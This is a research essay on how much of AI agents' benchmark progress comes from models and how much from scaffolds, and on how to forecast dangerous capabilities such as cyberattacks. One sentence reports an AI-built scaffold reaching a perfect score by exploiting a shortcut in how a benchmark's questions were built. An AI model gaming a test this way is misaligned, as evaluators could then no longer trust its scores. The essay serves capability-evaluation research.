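Variance also exaggerates the larger contribution because it uses squared differences. On Terminal-Bench, models account for 88% of the variance and scaffolds for 8%, but the standard deviation for models is only about 3.3 times that for scaffolds. If an agent's model and scaffold were each one standard deviation above average, about 23% of its advantage in log-odds would come from the scaffold. This example is not an estimate of progress, but it shows that 8% would be a poor guess for the scaffold's share of progress even if models and scaffolds had improved in proportion to their standard deviations.

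Leaderboard labels can also hide scaffold progress. Bulut removed version numbers from scaffold names, so all versions of a scaffold count as one. Liu and colleagues found three submissions from different dates that all paired EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, a spread of 23 percentage points. In Bulut's equation, such differences count towards the scaffold-model pair and not the scaffold, although changes to the scaffold are a likely cause.

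The hundredfold saving that Gundlach and colleagues found comes from switching between scaffolds that already exist, although they compare it with two years of falling prices. Someone using the worse scaffold can make this saving only once, and someone already using the better one saves nothing. The saving would measure progress only if the worse scaffold had been the best available at the earlier date. Gundlach and colleagues say their data cover too little time to show whether scaffolds have improved. Finding out would require a time leap test with dated versions of models and scaffolds, at the same budget.

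## Has the scaffold's contribution grown or shrunk as models improved?

In 2023, the main survey of the subject concluded that scaffolds and similar additions greatly improved performance, and that larger models often gained more from them. Since then, the gain from an elaborate scaffold has shrunk on bug fixing, the task developers have worked on most. The gain is still large on newer and harder tasks, though sometimes only the strongest models benefit.

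### The 2023 estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a finished model, including tools, prompts, agent scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each gain into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$ on its own and $p^*$ with an enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need compute $C'$ to score $p^*$, then

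$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Most of the enhancements came out above 5, and some above 20.

Their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, shows how this works. Google had trained its PaLM models on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. On a set of school mathematics problems, adding chain of thought to the model with 62 billion parameters (weights) improved results more than switching to the model with 540 billion. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 540/62, or 9.

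However, Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with better-trained models and questions that were mostly less mathematical. On seven of eight datasets, the gain was only 1.2 to 2. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless.

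Davidson and colleagues used results from the papers that introduced the enhancements, whose authors had reason to choose favourable tests, and ran no experiments themselves. The gains also depended on the benchmark. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained a factor of more than 20 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, but nothing on translation, although it had a translation tool. Two enhancements that each give a factor of 10 are unlikely to give a factor of 100 together, because they may correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected such diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

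The estimates are even less informative about scaffolds. Many of the enhancements involve fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. For agents, the compute-equivalent gain often has no meaningful value, because a bare language model can't browse the web or run code no matter how much compute went into training it. One of the few exceptions was a test of short programming problems, where GPT-3.5 in a scaffold that searches through possible solutions beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 probably took about 10 times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, but the scaffold used about 80 times as much inference compute as a single answer.

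### Bug fixing with successive models

SWE-bench Verified scores collected by Guo and colleagues seem to show that the scaffold's contribution has fallen steeply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, the range with publicly available scaffolds was only 73.2% to 77.6%.

Percentages have to bunch together as they approach 100, so the ranges are better compared in log-odds:

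$$\ln\frac{0.536}{0.464} - \ln\frac{0.336}{0.664} \approx 0.83, \qquad \ln\frac{0.776}{0.224} - \ln\frac{0.732}{0.268} \approx 0.24.$$

The range still shrinks by more than two thirds, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain the narrowing.

The choice of entries might affect this comparison. The older range covers six scaffolds and the newer one only three, and a larger set of scaffolds will tend to have a wider range. The newer range also mixes two models, since the lowest score belongs to Opus 4 and the other two to Opus 4.5. The older range similarly mixes model versions, since its lowest score dates from June 2024, before Anthropic released the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that other entries used. Without that score, the older range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or 0.18 in log-odds, which is no wider than the newer one. But the older range would be wider if it included a run from Liu and colleagues'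 larger collection in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 63%.

Comparing the same scaffolds on successive models avoids most of these problems. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using leaderboard results, with mini-SWE-agent as the reference scaffold. The last column shows the reported gains converted to log-odds.

| Scaffold | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
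|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 0.39 |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 4.1 | 0.18 |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 0.57 |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Shell and editing tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| Shell and editing tools | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| Shell and editing tools | Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 5.6 | 0.27 |

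With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single row is precise. But the gain falls for all three scaffolds on both scales.

Hu and colleagues also ran ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a much more elaborate scaffold. Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the lead rose and then fell. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, helped some later models more, and led by only 0.6 points with the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model may need some skill to benefit from a complex scaffold, but may stop needing one for this kind of task as it improves further.

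### Larger gains on harder tasks

ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, gave the opposite result. In Hu and colleagues' tests, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the full set of 200 tasks, Claude Code raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 52.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.8.

The records of individual runs suggest why. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max ran one target program 133 times to see how it behaved, but missed its main functions and passed 25% of the tests. It tried another target only three times before it started writing the new program, and passed 62%. Hu and colleagues built a scaffold called NanoHarness by adding a few parts to mini-SWE-agent, such as file tools and sub-agents that check the new program against the original. In NanoHarness, the model examined the first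 target 43 times and passed 68% of the tests, and examined the second 45 times and passed 75%.

Starace's comparison on GAIA has a similar pattern. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. That roughly held for the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Anthropic model tested, and between 4 and 13 points for the three leading models. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 gained the most of the Anthropic models, although differences in tools could explain much of its gain.

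Both studies ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off. Reasoning before each action is one of the main ways recent models plan and check their work, so these tests may exaggerate how much the models still need from a scaffold.

Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 don't have this limitation, and they show no clear narrowing either. Among 20 models that ran in at least three scaffolds, Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 percentage points between a model's best and worst scaffolds. GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6%, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59.4% and 80.2%. In log-odds, the gap is 0.65 for GPT-5 and 1.02 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People chose which combinations of model and scaffold to submit, so a wider gap could just mean that someone tried a worse scaffold.

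### Incomplete time leap tests

All these comparisons measure how much scaffolds differ for a given model. Measuring progress requires a time leap test, and two sets of public results come fairly close to one.

One is a complete set of four Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores from Guo and colleagues' collection. Terminus 2 is a simple open scaffold, and Codex CLI is the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex.

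| | Terminus 2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% |

Switching from Terminus 2 to Codex CLI adds 14.4 points to the older model's score and 8.9 to the newer one's, so the interaction is −5.5 points. The interaction is also negative in log-odds, where the gain falls from 0.59 to 0.37. Averaged over both orders of changing the model and scaffold, the model accounts for 16.1 of the 27.7 points gained and the scaffold for 11.7, or 42%. The two scaffolds were in use at the same time, and Terminus 2 isn't an earlier version of Codex CLI, so the 42% reflects the choice between two products and is only weak evidence of how fast scaffolds improved. OpenAI may also have updated Codex CLI between the two runs.

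The other case comes from CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing published research, and does involve an older and a newer scaffold. According to HAL's results page for *Claude Code*, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in that scaffold and Opus 4.5 scored 77.8%. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the newer model at 42.2% in CORE-Agent, HAL's earlier scaffold. The two 42.2% scores make the time leap test an exact tie, so the total gain splits evenly between model and scaffold, whatever Opus 4.1 scored in CORE-Agent. The interaction is almost certainly positive, because it could be negative only if Opus 4.1 had scored below 7% in CORE-Agent.

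With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model instead, the new scaffold wins by 4 points, or only two of the benchmark's 45 tasks. The budgets also differed, at $332 for Opus 4.1 in Claude Code and $87 for Opus 4.5. The grading contained a few errors, and the announcement *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Code's lead grew after manual correction. HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now treats the benchmark as solved.

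*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) helps explain how an old scaffold can hold back a strong model. With Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the agent took 41% of its answers from the text output of the researchers' unmodified code, compared with only 21% in CORE-Agent. In CORE-Agent, it more often read values from figures, and it succeeded only about half the time when it did this after abandoning the original code. Such habits depend on small details of tools and prompts, so Claude Code's advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

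A clean test would need archived versions of both models and scaffolds, the same budget for each run, and tasks that nobody had tuned for. Bulut points out that leaderboards rarely record the scaffold's version or how many attempts it allowed, and recommends running every new model in one reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. That would supply the missing comparisons from now on, but past comparisons are harder to reconstruct. Developers withdraw old models from their servers, and a new scaffold may require tool formats or long context windows that an old model lacks. Koch and colleagues had the same difficulty with solvers that would not run on old computers.

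### How models absorb the scaffold's work

The usual explanation for the narrowing on SWE-bench is absorption, meaning that developers train into the model what the scaffold used to supply. Early scaffolds specified when the model should plan, which tool it should use and when it should check its work. Developers now train models on many tasks with real tools and reward successful attempts, so the models learn to do these things unprompted. The scaffold then only has to run commands and return the results, which takes little code. With Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent's core of about 100 lines solves 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while the far more elaborate OpenHands solves 77.6%.

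Chain of thought, which began as a change to the prompt, is an early example of a gain that moved into the model's weights. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which fine-tuning a model on its own written reasoning improved its answers. Reasoning models now reason in writing by default.

Absorption distorts measurements of both model progress and the scaffold's contribution. Suppose an old model solves 30% of tasks in a plain loop and 50% in a scaffold that makes it check its work. The developer trains the next model to check its work without the scaffold, and it solves 50% in the plain loop and 52% in the scaffold. An evaluator who uses the plain loop as the reference scaffold records 20 points of model progress and sees the scaffold gap fall from 20 points to 2. But the best available agent has improved by only 2 points, because the old model already solved 50% of tasks in the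 scaffold.

A trend in reference-scaffold scores can therefore date an ability too late, because the scores rise only once the ability is trained into the model's weights. A small gap today is also poor evidence that scaffolds never contributed much. In this example, the interaction is −18 points because the new model and the new scaffold provide the same ability. The interactions on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were also negative, which fits the absorption argument but doesn't prove it, because better models and better scaffolds could both solve the same moderately difficult tasks and produce the same figures.

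Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether a model can learn to do what its scaffold does, using small networks on bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle. They placed a trained network in a scaffold that searched through possible steps and could retract bad ones. They then trained a student network of the same size on records of these searches. On its own, the student did worse than the scaffolded network, even with more data, longer training or different formats for the records. Larger students matched the scaffolded network and eventually beat it. On familiar data, a student of the original size could also match a simpler scaffold, which only deleted recent errors and tried again. In a separate arithmetic test, a longer chain of thought closed the gap.

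The paper's theoretical section explains why size and reasoning length matter. On a map of one-way roads, a scaffold can work out whether any route connects two distant towns by repeatedly calling a model that can only detect direct roads between towns, and keeping a list of the towns reached so far. A student without the scaffold must get the answer from the whole map at once. Gai and colleagues prove that no network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can do this for every map, even with a short chain of thought. The proof relies on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, $\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$, which implies that such route-finding needs more sequential steps than the network has.

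Newer models may still absorb a scaffold's contribution despite this limit, because they are often larger and reason for longer. But the limit suggests that absorption requires extra training or inference compute, and that a new model may still gain from a scaffold that does more than the model can do alone.

### Training the model and scaffold together

Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will still need scaffolds, because a model remembers nothing between calls except what the scaffold puts in its prompt, and replacing the model doesn't improve how the scaffold handles errors. They also point out that Anthropic has redesigned Claude Code's components, rather than removed them, as its models improved. They are right about memory, but mini-SWE-agent handles it just by appending every result to the prompt. A better model can also notice an error message and recover without special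 code. Their argument shows that some scaffold is always necessary, but a small one may be enough for many tasks.

Joint training is a better reason to doubt that scaffolds contribute less as models improve. If developers train a model inside the scaffold they sell, its score in a plain loop may understate what it can do in that scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, developers' own scaffolds score about 2 to 4 points above the best open ones for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. Guo and colleagues attribute this lead to better scaffold design, but joint training or larger budgets could also explain it. These explanations are hard to separate because the developers' scaffolds are closed.

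Joint training tends to produce a positive interaction because the model and scaffold suit each other, whereas absorption produces a negative one. Both can happen in the same training run, so the interaction on a benchmark may show only which effect was larger. The positive interaction on CORE-Bench is consistent with joint training, since Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the models that ran in it.

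Some researchers now train one model both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) does this with an 8-billion-parameter model, updating the weights as the scaffold changes. On one text-classification test, the model did about as well as a scaffold designed by a much stronger model. Such a system may have no separate "old scaffold" to pair with the new model.

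### Automated scaffold design

That stronger model was Claude Opus 4.6, working inside the system described in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026). Until recently, people improved scaffolds by reading failed runs and adjusting the code. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent does this. The agent receives a folder with the code, scores and complete logs of every scaffold tried so far. It looks for the causes of failures and writes new versions, which the system tests and adds to the folder. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours. In a text-classification test, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read the logs and 34.6% when it saw only earlier code and scores.

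On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from two good open scaffolds. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 74.7%, with the better of the two, to 76.4%, and Haiku 4.5's from 33.7% to 37.6%. These gains are small, and they may shrink on new tasks because the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. The evidence from text classification is cleaner because the search had not used the test examples. The new scaffold scored 48.6% on them, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed scaffold. Its lead was smaller, at 73.1% to 70.2%, on nine datasets that the search had not used at all.

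Gains are much larger when the starting point is a model with no scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI-built scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 48.8% to 76.3%. With the best scaffold, it also outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 without one. But on one benchmark the scaffold reached a perfect score by using a shortcut in how the questions were built. Most agent tasks already have competent scaffolds, so the Meta-Harness results are a better guide to how much automation would add to an existing agent.

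Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. Model progress may therefore speed up scaffold progress. A new model can also raise an old model's score by writing a better scaffold for it. A time leap test would credit this gain to the scaffold, even though it depended on the new model.

### Teams of agents

A scaffold's contribution can also grow again when it combines the work of many copies of a model as a team. Gai and colleagues tested a simple team on competition mathematics, using a small Qwen model. Some copies proposed solutions and others merged them, in a tree of 85 calls, and the team answered 43.6% of the problems correctly. The same model, fine-tuned on records of the team's work and answering alone, levelled off at about 36%. A larger model fine-tuned in the same way closed the gap. As the tree grew, the team kept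 improving after the lone model had stopped, so a developer can enlarge the team to keep outperforming a single fine-tuned copy of the same model.

Adding agents doesn't always help. On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues found that both models they tested scored lower with general sub-agents, such as a designer and a tester, than when working alone. These sub-agents also increased DeepSeek-V4-Pro's input text by 52% and its output text by 59%. Task-specific sub-agents, which studied the original program and compared the new one with it, raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points and DeepSeek's by 4.5. They increased input text by 7% for Qwen and reduced it by 10% for DeepSeek, while output text grew by 54% and 30%, respectively.

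## How should a forecast of a dangerous capability combine model and scaffold?

A forecast of a dangerous capability needs two trends, one for models in a fixed scaffold and one for the extra performance that the best available scaffold adds. Many forecasts use a single trend, often based on training compute, that either leaves scaffolds out or includes their effect without showing its size. That works only while scaffolds keep adding the same amount, but on bug fixing the gain from an elaborate scaffold has nearly disappeared since 2024.

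### Forecasts based on training compute

To make a compute-based forecast, a forecaster projects how much training compute leading developers will use, multiplies it by the expected improvement in training algorithms, and converts the result, called effective compute, into a test score.

A well-known estimate for the second step comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a standard equation for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

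$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues replaced $N$ and $D$ with effective values that grow every year even if the real ones stay the same:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)},$$

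where $Y$ is the year and $Y_0$ is a reference year. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Better algorithms therefore multiplied effective compute by about 2.7 a year, or by anything from 1.8 to 5.3 within that interval. Growth in actual training compute contributed even more to progress.

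This rate doesn't include scaffold progress, because Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text and excluded improvements made after training, such as chain-of-thought prompting and search. Scaffolds first affect the forecast at the third step, when the forecaster fits a curve from effective compute to the score on an agent benchmark. If all the scores come from one simple scaffold, the curve describes models in that scaffold, and the best agents score above it by an amount the forecast doesn't explain.

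If the scores come from a public leaderboard, each model arrives in whatever scaffold people were using at the time, and scaffold progress can pass for algorithmic progress. Suppose each doubling of effective compute adds 0.3 to the log-odds of success, and better scaffolds add 0.15 a year. Algorithms provide 12/8.4, or 1.43, doublings a year. A forecaster who fits leaderboard scores to training compute and date will find a yearly gain, over and above compute, of

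$$1.43 \times 0.3 + 0.15 \approx 0.58.$$

Crediting all of that to algorithms gives 0.58/0.3, or about 1.9 doublings a year, so algorithms seem to halve the required compute every 6.2 months instead of every 8.4. The resulting forecast of agents' scores will be right as long as scaffolds keep improving at the same pace. But anyone who uses the 6.2-month figure and then adds scaffold progress separately will count that progress twice.

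### Apollo Research's forecasts for early 2026

The most direct attempt to forecast model and scaffold progress separately comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods, each of which starts from a model's training compute or its release date. Some predict a benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score.

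They tried two such measures. One is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. The other, called PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. Pimpale and colleagues fitted each method to older models and checked its predictions for newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

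| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They chose release date and Elo, because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models and many of those models lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs. In this method, the leading Elo rating rises in a straight line with time $t$, and the score follows from the rating:

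$$\text{Elo} = c\,t + d, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\text{Elo} + b)}}.$$

The release date is a proxy for compute and algorithms together. The check was limited because the six benchmarks consist mostly of questions rather than agent tasks, and some test periods were only two months long.

For the low-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each run at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

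They forecast scores of about 55% and 85% for January 2026 (54% and 87% in the abstract). Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, allows a comparison:

| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 55% | 76.8% |
| Best scaffold | 85% | 77.6% in an open scaffold, about 80 to 82% in developers' own |
| Scaffold gap | 30 points | 1 to 5 points |

The forecast for the best agent was only 3 to 7 points too high, but both of its parts were far off. The model trend was about 22 points too low, and the gap was 25 to 29 points too wide. The ceiling at 100% doesn't explain the error in the gap, because the forecast was also wrong in log-odds, where it had the gap growing from 1.2 to 1.5 and the gap actually fell below 0.3.

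The low forecast was much too low and the high forecast was slightly too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models, then new, might make even the high one too low. Absorption probably explains both errors, since it raises scores in simple scaffolds and leaves less for elaborate ones to add.

Some of the 22 points may still come from the scaffold, because the outcome was measured with mini-SWE-agent, which is as simple as Apollo's scaffold but doesn't have its 50-message limit. Running Opus 4.5 in Apollo's original scaffold would show how much of the error comes from the model trend.

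Apollo's forecast from early 2025 also extended a gap between scaffolds that was near its peak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tracked the same kind of gap over two years. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside scaffolds had their largest advantage over a minimal one in late 2024, at almost 40%, and later tests showed signs of convergence. AISI couldn't tell whether the convergence reflected a lasting trend, a benchmark that had become too easy, or the time people need to build scaffolds for new models.

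Results from late 2026 suggest that the gap on bug fixing has stayed small. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study of five models on nearly 500 software tasks. The most elaborate and most minimal scaffolds had success rates within five points of each other, and a third scaffold did worse. The cost per task differed by up to a factor of three.

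The average hides differences between models. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examined tests by the company Ramp that ran models in both their developers' scaffolds and a generic one. In the generic scaffold, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points, Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. General ability, the explanation suggested by the title, accounts for only part of these differences, because Muse Wonder lost just 0.8 points despite scoring almost the same as GPT-6.1 Terra on a general index of ability.

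For Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high. They attribute the narrower gap to how little work people had put into scaffolds for that benchmark. A small gap on a dangerous capability could therefore mean that scaffolds don't help, or that few people have tried to build good ones.

### Scaffolds and budgets in cyberattack tests

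AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, command-line tool and handling of long tasks in one leading model's scaffold. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks was nearly 10 percentage points higher than with AISI's previous best scaffold. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised scaffold needed. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make nearly eight times as many attempts.

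This is the clearest public measurement of a scaffold gain on a dangerous capability, but it covers only one unnamed model from 2025. It is also unclear how much the scored tasks overlapped with those AISI used for tuning, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. A single measurement can't show whether the gap in this field is growing or shrinking.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a simple scaffold throughout to track the time horizon for cyberattacks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

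AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep models comparable over time and partly because current models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. In a separate test, where agents had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many, and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more.

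Recent models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. A fixed budget therefore understates the capabilities of new models more than those of old ones, and the resulting trend is probably too slow as well as too low. A forecaster who fixes both the scaffold and the budget to get clean comparisons will miss this interaction between model and budget.

### Little evidence in biology and AI research

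Published results in biology rarely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. AISI gave models tools such as web search for some digital design tasks, and their scores rose over time. It credits much of the time saved to agents' ability to find and combine information on their own. But every model in those tests had the tools, so the results can't show what the tools added. Studies of people planning or carrying out laboratory work usually compare people given an AI model with people given only the internet. To measure the scaffold's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same model in different scaffolds. Wang and colleagues' medical tests show that scaffolds can matter outside software, but those tests involved reading patient histories, which is a poor substitute for laboratory work.

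For AI research, Pimpale and colleagues used RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on machine-learning engineering. They forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026, where 1 is the experts' level. They made no high-elicitation forecast, because nobody had published scores from a serious attempt at elicitation. They forecast that agents would reach 1 around December 2026, but the 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, is too wide to be of much use.

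Newer studies of AI research mostly vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, gave people eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that runs with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The same design would work for scaffolds if everyone used the same model and was randomly assigned a scaffold.

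The largest known scaffold gain on a research-like task is Claude Code's on CORE-Bench Hard, but that benchmark tests reproducing published results, which is only a small part of research. For both biology and AI research, a forecaster currently has to assume a scaffold gain, and should state that it is an assumption.

### A procedure with separate trends

Much as Bulut recommends, the forecaster first runs every new model in one fixed reference scaffold, and runs the strongest few on the same tasks in the best scaffold they can obtain as well. Because of the problem with AISI's token limit, the forecaster should run each model at two or more token budgets to see whether newer models gain more from the larger one.

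Fitting a time horizon to each set of results gives a horizon $H$ for the reference scaffold and a longer one, $kH$, for the best scaffold. The factor $k$ is the scaffold gap expressed as a multiple. If the reference horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $T$ months, then after $t$ months the best agent's horizon is

$$k H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}.$$

Setting this equal to a dangerous level $H^*$ and solving for $t$ gives

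$$t^* = T \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0} - T \log_2 k.$$

The second term is how much sooner the scaffold makes the crossing happen. A METR study from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a scaffold that doubles the horizon brings the crossing forward by 3.6 months, and one that multiplies it by 1.5 does so by $3.6 \times \log_2 1.5$, or about 2.1 months. With AISI's older estimate of eight months per doubling, the same scaffolds would bring it forward by 8 and 4.7 months, because a given scaffold gain saves more time when models improve more slowly.

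So far $k$ is constant, which is the assumption that failed in Apollo's case. To allow for interaction, let $\log_2 k$ start at $\log_2 k_0$ and change by $\gamma$ each month. The crossing then comes at

$$t^* = \frac{\log_2 (H^*/H_0) - \log_2 k_0}{1/T + \gamma}.$$

A negative $\gamma$ represents models absorbing the scaffold's work. A positive one represents scaffolds that help stronger models more.

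Suppose the reference horizon is 27 hours, the longest that Kinniment and colleagues found for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Suppose also that a capability becomes dangerous when agents can succeed half the time on tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Effect of the best scaffold on the time horizon | Months until the crossing | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 0 |
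| 1.5 times, constant | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| Doubles it, constant | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Doubles it now, shrinking to nothing over a year | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Doubles it now, growing to 4 times over a year | 4.3 | 4.9 |

The last three rows use the same measured gap, but their dates span almost four months. The record on SWE-bench Verified supports a shrinking gap, while the results on ProgramBench, where only the newest models gained from an elaborate scaffold, fit a growing one. For cyberattacks, there is too little evidence to tell how the gap will change, so forecasters should give a range of about four to nine months and state the assumption behind each end.

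The example treats METR's trend as a reference trend, which is only roughly true. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's staff choose a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks and adjust it where it fails, so the trend already includes some scaffold progress. To avoid counting that progress twice, $k$ should measure how much better the best scaffold is than the one METR chose. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex suggests that $k$ may be close to 1 for public scaffolds on this kind of task.

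The tasks for measuring $k$ should resemble the dangerous ones as closely as possible. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 coding tasks in both Anthropic's scaffold and a neutral one, and the overall scores differed by about one point. But Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points behind on tasks from code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on contest problems. There were only 19 contest problems, and Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it does replicate, an average gap near zero could hide a large gain on the tasks a forecaster is worried about.

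Those tasks should also be about as long as the ones at the edge of current models' ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A scaffold that doubled an old model's horizon from 5 to 10 minutes may have added very little ability, so that doubling shouldn't be used in a forecast about tasks that take days.

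### How uncertain are the dates?

The starting horizon is often as uncertain as the scaffold gain. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction. At the current pace, that shifts the forecast crossing by 3.6 months either way. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could also make the 50% horizons of recent models up to 35% shorter, which would delay the crossing by up to about 2.2 months.

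The doubling time is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would change the 9.2 months in the example by less than a month. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to 4.3 months. Part of that error would cancel if the same people timed the dangerous task, since overestimating completion times would then raise both $H_0$ and $H^*$.

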